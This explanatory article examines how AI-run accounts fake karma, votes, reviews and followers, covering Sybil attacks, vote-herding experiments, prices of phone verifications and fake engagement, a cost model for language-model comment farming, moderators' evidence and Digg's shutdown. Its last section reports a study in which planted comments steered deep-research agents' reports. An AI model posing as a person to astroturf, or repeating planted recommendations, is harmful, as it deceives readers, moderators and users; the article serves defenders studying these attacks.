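# AI accounts and online reputation systems: how karma, followers and reviews are faked, and how to test and defend them

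## What karma, follower counts and review scores measure, and what they assume

A reputation system collects votes, ratings or follows and turns them into a public score for an account, post, product or business. Discussion sites use these scores to decide which posts most people see. Shops use them to help buyers choose between sellers that nobody they know has dealt with, and social networks show them beside a person's name. Engineers designed most of these systems when every account, comment and review took someone a few minutes to create. Language models, which write text on request, have removed most of that work. How badly this damages a score depends on how the site computes it.

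### Four scores, step by step

Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topic communities called subreddits, lets each registered user cast one upvote or downvote on any post or comment. The item's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introductory guide, gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which make a score of 8. If two posts both have a score of 8, the site places the newer one higher.

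Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, took apart the rule behind this order, which was then public. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it reads:

rank value = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds / 45,000

Since 45,000 seconds are 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to hold its place against one posted 12.5 hours later. The logarithm also gives early votes much more weight than later ones. Adding ten net votes to a post that has one raises its rank value as much as posting it 13 hours later would, but adding ten to a post that already has 1,000 has the same effect as posting it about three minutes later. Miller also noticed that the formula uses the margin between upvotes and downvotes and ignores their proportion, so a post with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes beats one of the same age with 15 upvotes and no downvotes.

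Reddit's current ranking is proprietary, so outsiders have to infer it. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), recorded the top 100 posts of r/popular, one of Reddit's default feeds, every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the best predictors of how long a post stayed in the feed and whether it climbed were its total comments and its recent comments and votes. Comments, like votes, seem to push a post up, which matters for accounts whose main strength is writing.

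Reddit's default order for comments is called "best". According to Singlelunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), it ranks each comment by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its share of upvotes. This holds back comments with few votes, and one that 85% of voters like needs about 25 votes before its rank value settles. But a comment with few votes can still rank high. With the usual two-sided interval, 13 upvotes and no downvotes outrank 85 upvotes and 15 downvotes.

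An account's karma on Reddit is the running total of the karma from its posts and comments, as the software company Zapier describes. At first each net upvote adds about one point, but the technology site MakeUseOf reports that once an account's karma reaches the thousands, an undisclosed anti-spam formula makes it track upvotes less closely. Karma isn't divided by the number of posts or comments, so a thousand mediocre comments can earn as much as ten excellent ones.

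In its most basic form, a product's review score is the mean of the one-to-five-star ratings buyers give it. Ten fake five-star reviews raise a product with 20 ratings from 3.5 to 4.0, but they raise a product with 2,000 ratings only from 3.5 to 3.51. Fake reviews therefore raise the average most on listings with few ratings, such as new ones.

A follower count is the number of accounts that have pressed "follow". Nobody can lower it with a downvote, and a follower who stopped reading years ago counts as much as one who reads daily.

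On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A user whose view has shifted replies to the comment responsible with the mark ∆, called a delta, and explains what changed. A bot checks the reply and adds one to the delta count beside the commenter's name. Because it requires an explanation, a delta takes more effort than an upvote and comes closer to measuring persuasion, though it still depends on the user reporting their own change of view accurately.

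High scores bring an account both readers and privileges. Online Tech Tips notes that some subreddits automatically block posts from accounts with little karma. The repair site iFixit requires 20 reputation points to comment on someone's post and 500 to create a topic. Karma can also affect income. Under the Contributor Program that Reddit launched in 2023, Search Engine Journal listed payments of about $0.90 per "gold" award for accounts with 100 to 4,999 karma and $1.00 for accounts above that, though these rates may have changed. Star averages influence purchases, and follower counts help an account look worth listening to or sponsoring. A delta count unlocks few formal privileges, but other users can read it as a record of minds changed.

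All of this makes sense if one account is roughly one person, if writing takes time, and if votes are independent judgements.

### One account, one person

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that a system counts as separate people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines for safety. If those machines are really one machine using several identities, the extra copies add no protection.

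Suppose such a network has no central body to vouch for identities. It can still test newcomers, for instance with a puzzle that takes a computer some time to solve. Douceur proved how little this achieves:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members.
- If the network does not test everyone at the same moment, the number has no ceiling, because the attacker solves one puzzle, frees the machine and solves the next.
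- Vouching by existing members fails as well. Where, say, five vouchers suffice, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can vouch for any number of others.
- If members run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of them and collect enough vouchers for every one.

Without a central authority, Douceur concluded, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

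A company such as Reddit could require one account per person, because it is a central authority and the proof applies only to systems without one. But a site that asks only for an email address relies on email providers to limit accounts, and they give out addresses freely. A puzzle at sign-up doesn't solve this, since an attacker can complete it for one account after another. Douceur warned about relying on another system for security, because a change to that system can undo the protection without anyone noticing. When the assumption of one account per person fails, a vote total can count the same person once for each account they run. Better counting rules help, within limits that theorists have proved.

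Easy registration does damage even if nobody runs two accounts at once, because a person can misbehave, abandon the account and return under a new name with a clean record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, working paper 1999, journal article 2001) models how this affects everyone else. In the model, members of a large population are paired at random each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. Each round, a fraction α of the players is replaced by newcomers, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

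With permanent names, players can punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and the average payoff stays close to 1. If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement that still works, which they call paying dues. Veterans distrust all newcomers, including honest ones, and may exploit them some of the time. Newcomers put up with this, and veterans stay honest because they would have to go through it again if they changed names. The average payoff falls to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round. The central result is that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players make mistakes.

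Karma minimums are dues of this kind. So was the practice of some eBay sellers, who shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, which a girl who said she was 15 had deceived for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. If a site instead charges for each new name, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest people who are poor.

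Requiring newcomers to earn karma deters cheats only while earning it takes them about as much effort as it takes anyone else. An operator (the person or organisation that sets up an account and gives it its goal) can use a language model to write comments and earn karma on hundreds of accounts, with less effort per account than a human newcomer needs. A site that responds by raising its karma minimum may mostly burden human newcomers.

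### Writing takes time

Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, a researcher of online communities, that some people claim one can have as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create. In practice, time and energy limited how many personas a person could create. They also protected the scores, because as long as comments took effort to write, readers could more or less keep up, and enough people saw each comment for its score to be meaningful.

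Moltbook shows what a voting system can look like without that ceiling. It is a social network with karma, upvotes and downvotes much like Reddit's, but every participant is an AI agent, a language model that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. The median time to a first comment was 55 seconds, but 97.3% of comments had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. With nearly every comment at zero, the scores could not separate good comments from bad ones. The site's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents ignored this until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran.

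Moltbook is a poor stand-in for Reddit, because its agents did both the writing and the voting and had no stake in either. But the arithmetic still applies to Reddit, since human readers don't get more time to read when writing becomes easier. Glenski and Weninger (2016) noted in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, although popular posts often drew thousands. If the number of comments grew tenfold, the extra ones would either go unread or push others out of the top 200. Each score would then rest on fewer votes, making it easier to move.

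### Votes are independent judgements

The average of a crowd's guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses, but much of that advantage disappears when people copy one another. Most sites make copying easy by showing the current score next to the item people are rating.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), measured the copying on a live news-discussion site similar to Reddit, whose name they could not disclose. They assigned comments to treatments at random so that they could separate the effect of a comment's score from that of its quality. As Taylor explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a comment with a high score may keep collecting upvotes because people follow the score or because the comment is good. Over five months, according to Wikipedia's *Social influence bias*, the researchers gave 4,049 comments an artificial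 upvote and 1,942 an artificial downvote, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments alone.

The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untreated one, MIT News reported. The upvoted comments ended up scoring 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Planted downvotes attracted further downvotes, but they also drew extra upvotes from readers who seem to have wanted to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Taylor and colleagues found little sign that the planted votes had merely attracted more positive voters, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the same comment differently.

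Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who was not involved, wondered whether the forgiving treatment of downvotes was unique to that site. The results on Reddit were different. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked a new post or comment every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They recorded each one's score four days later, for a total of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

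| Effect on the final score | Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Glenski and Weninger, posts | Glenski and Weninger, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted upvote | +25% | +11% | no significant gain |
| One planted downvote | no lasting change | −5% | −37% |

The most likely reason the experiments disagree about comments is that the sites order them differently. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time, so readers could still see a downvoted comment and upvote it. Reddit orders them by votes, so readers who would have upvoted a comment may never see it if it sinks early. A few items with very high scores also dominate averages like these, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effects. Still, both experiments found that a single vote that reflects no opinion of the content can change the final total.

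This makes the other two failures worse. Someone with a dozen spare accounts only has to supply a post's first few votes, and real people supply the rest. Deleting the planted votes afterwards does not undo this effect. When Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups, the differences remained. A higher position also helps a post, even with readers who never look at its score. Chan and colleagues found that posts that moved up r/popular went on to receive more comments.

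### Who runs the accounts, and why

The word "bot" covers many kinds of automated account, which strain a reputation system in different ways. A scripted bot follows a fixed program. Glenski and Weninger's scripted bot wrote no text, and when they checked, they found no sign that Reddit had blocked it or ignored its votes.

An AI account is one whose posts, votes or reviews come mostly from a language model. If the account is supervised, a person reads each draft before posting it, so the operator's reading time limits the output, and somebody has knowingly approved every false statement. An autonomous AI agent posts without this review. On Moltbook, a person verifies the agent once, at registration. After that, the agent fetches its instructions every 30 minutes by default, checks the feed and decides whether to post. A reader usually cannot tell from a single comment whether a person approved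 it.

Much of this use does not harm the scores. When someone posts their own opinions under one name and has a language model tidy up their English, writing takes less effort, but the other two assumptions still hold.

Harmful operators have different goals. Marketers want a product to come up in conversations that look spontaneous. This is called astroturfing, which is paid or coordinated promotion disguised as the independent opinion of ordinary users, and a few accounts with a believable history may be enough for it. Sellers want to change the star average on one of their listings or a rival's, which takes many reviews. Influence campaigns fake agreement, so they need accounts that seem unconnected. The herding in the politics section of the 2013 experiment suggests that a little fake agreement can have a large effect. Karma farmers have no message to promote. They post to raise an account's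 score, then use the account or sell it to one of the other operators.

Researchers run such accounts too. Glenski and Weninger wanted to measure herding, and the team that secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview in 2025 wanted to measure persuasion. Both had a reason other than profit to stay hidden, since people who know they are in an experiment may vote and argue differently.

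## What it costs to fake a reputation

Faking a score makes sense to an operator only if it brings in more than it costs. Someone who runs a reputation system can estimate this for their own site:

expected gain = V − (A + T + E) − p × L

V is what the raised score is worth to the operator. A is the cost of accounts, T is the cost of the text they post, and E is the cost of votes, likes or follows bought from others. The last term is p, the chance that the site detects the operation, multiplied by L, what the operator then loses.

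V depends on the attacker. For a seller, it is the extra profit from a better star average. It may be far higher for a government that wants to sway an election. For a karma farmer, it is the resale price of the account. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 listings and found median asking prices of $298 for an Instagram account and $755 for a TikTok account. Asking prices can overstate sale prices, though. On the resale market that *Chameleon Channels* (2025) studied, 16 accounts were listed for more than $1 million each, but the 1,590 transactions that disclosed an amount averaged about $730.

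Language models changed some of these terms much more than others:

- T fell most, because a model writes a comment for a fraction of a cent.
- A hardly moved, since a new account usually needs a phone number and a model can't supply one.
- E did not fall directly either. An upvote contains no text, although a well-written comment may attract real upvotes that the operator would otherwise have to buy.
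- L fell along with T, because the text on a deleted account is now cheap to replace.
- p probably fell for accounts that write well. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe newer fake accounts that post fitting comments under journalists' and influencers' posts, where older ones mostly boosted each other.

Accounts that replace deleted ones can go under A or under L, but not both. The worked example below puts them under A.

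### The price of a verified account

Most large platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, which is meant to show that a person with a phone is signing up. Suppliers get around this with SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold up to thousands of SIM cards (the chips that give a phone its number). They sell the codes one at a time.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presented the first systematic record of these prices. The team's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) collects them daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index uses prices from four of these at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, or five, according to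 *Methodology* on COTSI's website. Each average gives more weight to prices at which vendors have more verifications in stock.

These are the averages for the study period, from July 2024 to July 2025:

| Platform, all countries | Price of one verification | Country, all platforms | Price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
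| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | Australia | $3.24 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Japan | $4.93 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | | |

Telegram and WhatsApp accounts cost about ten times as much as Instagram accounts because they are tied to a visible phone number. Recipients can see which country a message's number comes from, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing.

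The same difference appears before elections. The researchers looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price of a verification rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between price and elections on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the rise to extra demand from influence campaigns. It is too small to deter anyone, because at the average WhatsApp price it adds only about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

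Buying a phone verification also doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the gap came from the type of SIM. Platforms block many virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand, but a number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's.

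One phone number can also verify several accounts, so multiplying the price of a number by the number of accounts may overstate an attacker's costs. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates by how much. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs another c for things like an email address, then g accounts cost g(K + c) with separate numbers but K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared ones, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. The paper applies this to prices from an earlier study of Google accounts, collected in 2013 and 2014. A single-use code then cost 14 cents, and a SIM card that could verify at least five accounts cost between 14 and 42 cents. With SIM cards at 42 cents, 60 accounts cost $8.74 using separate codes and $5.38 using shared cards. Across the range of SIM prices, counting one code per account overstated the attacker's costs by a factor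 of 1.6 to 4.3.

The prices are old, but the comparison of defences is still useful. With SIM cards at 42 cents, limiting each number to three accounts raised the attacker's cost back to $8.74 and cost a person with one account nothing. Raising the price of codes by a cent made honest users pay more but didn't raise the cost for the attacker, who was using SIM cards. The calculation leaves out people with good reasons to keep several accounts on one number, and a strict limit would inconvenience them.

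### Rules on SIM cards

The Cambridge team argues that SIM regulation would discourage manipulation by making accounts more expensive. Its main evidence is that verifications are also expensive in countries where SIM cards are expensive. But Japan and Australia have both high SIM costs and photo ID rules, so we can't tell from their prices alone how much each factor contributes.

Sellers can also switch countries. The University of Cambridge notes that after Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, vendors had suspended Russian verifications by September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A national rule should therefore help most on apps that display the phone number, and much less on a discussion site or a shop, where a foreign number works equally well.

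Britain is now testing this. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its ban on SIM farms had taken effect by early November. SIM farms are devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in turn, to send texts or make calls in bulk, according to *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026). The Home Office, the ministry behind the law, proposed separate offences for possessing and supplying them, with an unlimited fine in England and Wales. People with a good reason, or suppliers who have made adequate checks, have a defence.

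In the House of Lords in January 2026, some peers wanted the bill to cover virtual SIMs too, and Lord Clement-Jones supported their amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). According to Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms industry body, the fraud minister resisted it and called physical SIM farms the most immediate and proven risk. The Cambridge success rates support that priority, since physical cards provide the verifications that work. But Dek says platforms also struggle to tell a customer's number from one on an ordinary carrier's eSIM, which is downloaded rather than inserted.

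It is too early to say whether the ban has made fake accounts more expensive. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that SIM farms let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts", but the eight arrests announced that week came from an investigation into stolen payment card details. A lasting rise in the index's UK price, which averaged 10 cents before the ban, would be clearer evidence.

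### The price of fake engagement

An operator can also buy votes directly instead of acquiring accounts. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement for its own test posts in six rounds since 2019 to see what platforms remove. In the latest round, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views on seven platforms, delivered by at least 30,011 accounts. They put the cost at €252, but their summary gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so unit prices are approximate.

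Five weeks later the team checked which of these accounts were still online. Platforms had removed an average of 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. The report also gives market prices for fake accounts, and dividing each price by the share of accounts that survived gives a rough price per surviving account:

| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
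|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |

The accounts on sale may not be the same kind as those that delivered the engagement, so only large differences mean much. X and TikTok come out almost equal because X's accounts are cheap but mostly disappear, while TikTok's cost over five times as much but nearly all survive. VKontakte, a Russian social network, differs greatly from the others.

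Some of these accounts cost less than the average verification in the Cambridge index. One likely reason is that the index reports an average, while an attacker looks for the cheapest offer. Another is that several accounts may share a phone number.

Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its votes. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, but about 70% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. On X, 43% remained, and on Bluesky all of it did, although Bluesky had removed more than half of the accounts.

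### A worked example

Suppose an operator wants 50 accounts to post 30 comments each, 1,500 in all. Each comment is 300 tokens long, or a little over 200 words (a token is a word or part of a word).

A person who spends three minutes on each comment needs 75 hours, which costs $375 at $5 an hour. This is a low estimate, because three minutes is barely enough to type 200 words. A language model has to produce 450,000 tokens, which costs $4.50 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Having the model read each thread first would add a few dollars, and a cheaper model would cost well under a dollar.

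COTSI puts a typical verification at around 50 cents, so 50 accounts add $25. This brings the cost of the whole attack to $400 with a human writer and $29.50 with a model. The accounts make up 6% of the total with a human writer and 85% with a model.

If the site removes a share r of the accounts, along with everything they posted, the operator must start with 50/(1 − r) accounts to have 50 left. Each lost account wastes the 50 cents spent on verification and the cost of its 30 comments, which is $7.50 if a person wrote them but only 9 cents if a model did.

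| Share of accounts removed | Accounts needed | Total cost, human writer | Total cost, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | $400 | $30 |
| 10% | 56 | $444 | $33 |
| 20% | 63 | $500 | $37 |
| 40% | 83 | $667 | $49 |
| 80% | 250 | $2,000 | $148 |

Doubling the removal rate from 10% to 20% adds only an eighth to the operator's bill, but doubling it from 40% to 80% triples the bill. A site that already catches many fake accounts therefore gains the most from catching more. The proportions are the same for both kinds of writer, but going from 40% to 80% used to add $1,333 to the operator's bill and now adds $98.

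An account would have to cost $7.91 for the attack to cost as much as it did with a human writer. That is more than the average price of a verification in any country in the Cambridge table. Identity checks could raise the price that far, though they would burden honest users somewhat. A rule that only accounts with a history may post or vote could also raise it enough, if the operator had to buy that history for anything near $298, the median asking price for an Instagram account. An operator who can build up a history with a language model pays much less.

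The accounts' share of the total cost depends on their price. At the index price of 10 cents per Instagram account, 50 accounts cost $5, about the same as the text. At the euro-cent prices in the NATO StratCom COE report, the accounts can cost less than the text, and both costs are small.

The table also assumes that removal comes in time. Under Reddit's once-public ranking formula, which favours new posts, votes matter most in the first day. In the 2025 purchases, about 76.5% of the engagement arrived within 72 hours. An account that the site deletes five weeks later has usually served its purpose, so the operator has no reason to replace it. Defenders who put their own removal rate into this calculation should count only accounts caught before the score had its effect.

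### Was faking already cheap?

Language models arguably changed less than the example suggests, because fake engagement was cheap long before them. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid freelancers $251.90 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts. That is 11 cents each, about the price the Cambridge index gives for verifying an account on Instagram or TikTok today. In 2019, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, and four-fifths of the purchases were still online four weeks later.

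Comments were cheap too. The experiment in NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (2023) ran in September and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. According to COTSI, €10 bought 200 comments at that time. At that rate, 1,500 comments cost €75, far less than the $375 in the example.

This objection is fair for anyone who only needs volume, since likes, views and follows contain no text and a stock phrase will do for many comments. It is weaker where a comment has to answer what someone else wrote, as on r/changemyview, because an operator can't prepare such comments in bulk. The drop in cost from $375 to $4.50 applies to these comments.

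The 2025 round of purchases delivered five times as many comments as the 2019 round for slightly less money, but only about one and a half times as many likes. This could reflect a fall in the price of text, but the platforms and packages differed between the rounds, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues don't say how the sellers produced their comments.

Prices are useful for comparing platforms and countries, and for checking whether a new rule has made accounts more expensive. The Cambridge team attributes the rise before elections to demand, while Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat high account prices partly as a sign of stronger defences. A rising price alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes. Listed prices and stock also don't show how much is sold. Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced some of the payments for the NATO StratCom COE study, and the largest provider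 it could follow had received about $265,000 in 26 months. That is probably a minimum, because a seller can use many cryptocurrency addresses.

No market lists V or p for a particular site. A shop can estimate V from how its sales change when a listing's average rating rises, and any site can estimate p by comparing when it removed accounts with when those accounts voted. But those records include only the fake accounts the site has caught, so the true p is lower than they suggest.

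## How AI accounts gather karma, votes and followers

An operator who can easily get accounts and generate text still has to use them to build a score. On Reddit, each account needs enough history to meet a subreddit's entry rules and enough variety in its activity to look like a person's. The volunteer moderators who run each subreddit see only part of this activity.

### The life of a farmed account

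Reddit accounts belong to the whole site, not to a subreddit, so moderators first see an account when it posts. They can then check its age, karma and visible history. Reddit sees much more. lyra (2026), in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, describes accidentally receiving some of the site's internal spam notes in 2021 while moderating a few small subreddits. Moderators normally learn only that an automatic filter removed a comment, but the leaked notes also gave a spam score and technical details about the account and its connection. The filter has probably changed since then, but Reddit still does much of its checking where moderators can't see it. The company said in July 2026 that it looks for warning signs as soon as someone creates an account.

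Since March 2026, Reddit accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an [App] label, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Farmed accounts don't carry the label because they have to pass for people.

The account then posts harmless things to gain karma. Some bots repost previously popular content. A language model can instead write agreeable replies in busy threads, and no single reply breaks a rule. Each team of moderators mainly sees its own subreddit, so if an account leaves ten comments in each of 20 subreddits, every team sees ten ordinary comments.

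A moderator who opens the account's profile may find clues such as identical phrasing under unrelated posts or a life story that changes from one subreddit to the next. The karma total is not much help, since an account can build it up just by posting a lot. Posting in bursts is weak evidence too, since plenty of people do that on a day off. Removing the account at this stage would prevent all the later harm, but this is also when the moderator has the least evidence against it and no complaint to act on.

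Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and self-experimentation, found accounts mentioning brand names in busy threads at well-chosen moments. The accounts had posting histories and natural-looking engagement. The moderators said automated tools missed these accounts, so they increasingly had to spot the patterns themselves.

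404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* includes an example from one of these moderators. Someone posted a question about their cholesterol with screenshots from an app that tracks doses of peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which companies sell as unapproved treatments). After comments came in, the poster edited the question to add a link to the app, explaining that people kept asking about it. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to post the comments in a planned order, and eventually deleted the thread. The post had no link at first and looked like a request for help, so a moderator who approved it on the first day would have had to return to it to see the evidence, which was in the edit and the sequence of replies.

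Moderators see even less when an operator uses the account to vote, because Reddit shows them a post's score but not who voted. A burst of bought upvotes therefore looks like real interest. Only Reddit can check whether the same accounts keep voting together.

Some promoters become moderators themselves. Shanzila Ahmed, who runs ReachLLM, a startup that tries to get brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that some customers in niche industries had succeeded by creating their own subreddits (The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). The promoter decides which posts to remove from such a subreddit, so only Reddit or a user's report can stop the promotion.

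An operator who has finished with an account can sell it. The name, karma and creation date stay the same, and moderators get no notice of the new owner. They might see a long gap in posting followed by a new subject or a different style of English, but the account of a person who returns to Reddit with a new hobby looks the same.

Other accounts are eventually removed. A moderator can delete an account's posts and ban it from one subreddit, but the account keeps its karma and can stay active elsewhere. Reddit can suspend the account across the whole site or shadowban it, which hides its posts from other users without notifying whoever runs it. Moderators often see that Reddit has acted but not why, so they can't easily check whether the pattern that made them suspicious was a reliable sign.

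### Followers without readers

Karma requires votes, but a group of accounts can gain followers just by following each other. If 1,000 accounts do this, each has 999 followers, even if nobody reads its posts.

The fox8 botnet, which Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023, was an early network of this kind run with a language model. Its 1,140 accounts on Twitter, now X, followed and replied to one another and promoted cryptocurrency websites. Yang and Menczer found them because the operator had failed to filter out the model's refusals, so some accounts posted the phrase "as an AI language model". This clue is of little use now because operators can filter out such phrases automatically.

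The pattern of follows is harder to hide. An auditor can check how many of an account's followers also follow each other, and how many people outside the group reply. Fans of the same band and colleagues form tight groups too, so a dense network is only a reason to look further. Replies from outside the group are better evidence that the account reaches anyone, although an operator can buy those too.

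### Digg's two months in public

On a new site, farmed accounts can arrive before human users do. Digg, where people submit links and vote on them, was popular in the 2000s, but its owners split it up in 2012. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in March 2025 with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian and other investors (9to5Mac, *Digg and Reddit creators relaunch Digg to compete with Reddit*). An open beta began in January 2026, after several months of paid early access (PC Gamer, 2026).

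The new owners planned for bots. When they announced the relaunch, Rose told The Verge (2026) that AI could "remove the janitorial work of moderators and community managers". Slashdot's *Digg Launches Its New Reddit Rival To the Public* (2026) reports that by January, Rose was also proposing to combine many small proofs of trustworthiness. A community for owners of Oura smart rings could require members to prove they owned one, and Digg's app could record that several members had attended the same meetup. Rose didn't expect any one of these to be a "silver bullet".

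Digg closed the site on 13 March and laid off much of its staff. Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), by its chief executive Justin Mezzell, gives bots as one of two reasons. As soon as the beta opened, spammers were telling each other that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link there could raise a website in search results. Within hours, Digg faced more AI agents and automated accounts than it had expected. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own tools and hired outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough". He argued that if a site can't trust its votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

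Mezzell did not say whether Digg ever used Rose's small proofs, such as ring ownership or meetups. Digg's failure is therefore evidence against the tools it bought and built, but we can infer little from it about whether those proofs would have worked.

The other reason was that people didn't leave the sites they already used. A discussion site becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Mezzell wrote that network effects "aren't just a moat, they're a wall". Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also reported both the bots and Digg's failure to establish itself against existing platforms.

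Mezzell gave no figures for human users, total votes or the share of votes that were fake, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. A company that closes after two months also has some reason to emphasise an attack over a lack of interest, though Mezzell was open about both.

The two problems make each other worse. A site with few users is easy to manipulate, like a product with few ratings, and newcomers who find manipulated rankings have little reason to stay. Digg's position was particularly bad because its former voters had left and its old web address was valuable to spammers from the first day. Digg would probably have struggled to win people from Reddit even without bots, but because of them it had very little time to try.

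Rose returned to the company full-time in April to lead a smaller team. In May, Digg came back as a site that aggregates news about AI, starting with a test version at a different address, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Mezzell had already written that Digg could never win by presenting itself as an alternative to the big sites.

### Comments written for chatbots

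Spammers came to Digg because Google valued its links, and they now come to Reddit because chatbots quote it. OpenAI and Google both have deals to use Reddit's content, and people who ask a chatbot what to buy may get an answer based on a Reddit thread. Marketers call trying to influence these answers generative engine optimisation or AI-engine optimisation. Investors valued Profound, a marketing firm in this business, at more than $1 billion in February 2026.

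In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators said companies were using the subreddit to influence AI search engines. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* adds that interest in peptides and the use of AI to write posts had surged, and that the moderators worried about the safety and sourcing of the products. Banning a whole subject spares moderators from deciding which posts are genuine, but it also blocks posts from members who really want to discuss it.

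*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested how much a planted comment can influence deep-research agents, which are AI agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The team, at Cornell Tech, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. For each agent and topic, they picked the page of user-written content that came up most often in its searches. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin, so nothing false went onto the real web.

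| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered page came up in the agent's searches | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| The report named the fake item, when the page came up | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| The report named the fake item, all questions | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. It better indicates what an attacker would gain, since nobody can make an agent find a particular page. The agents never named a fake item when they hadn't found the altered page.

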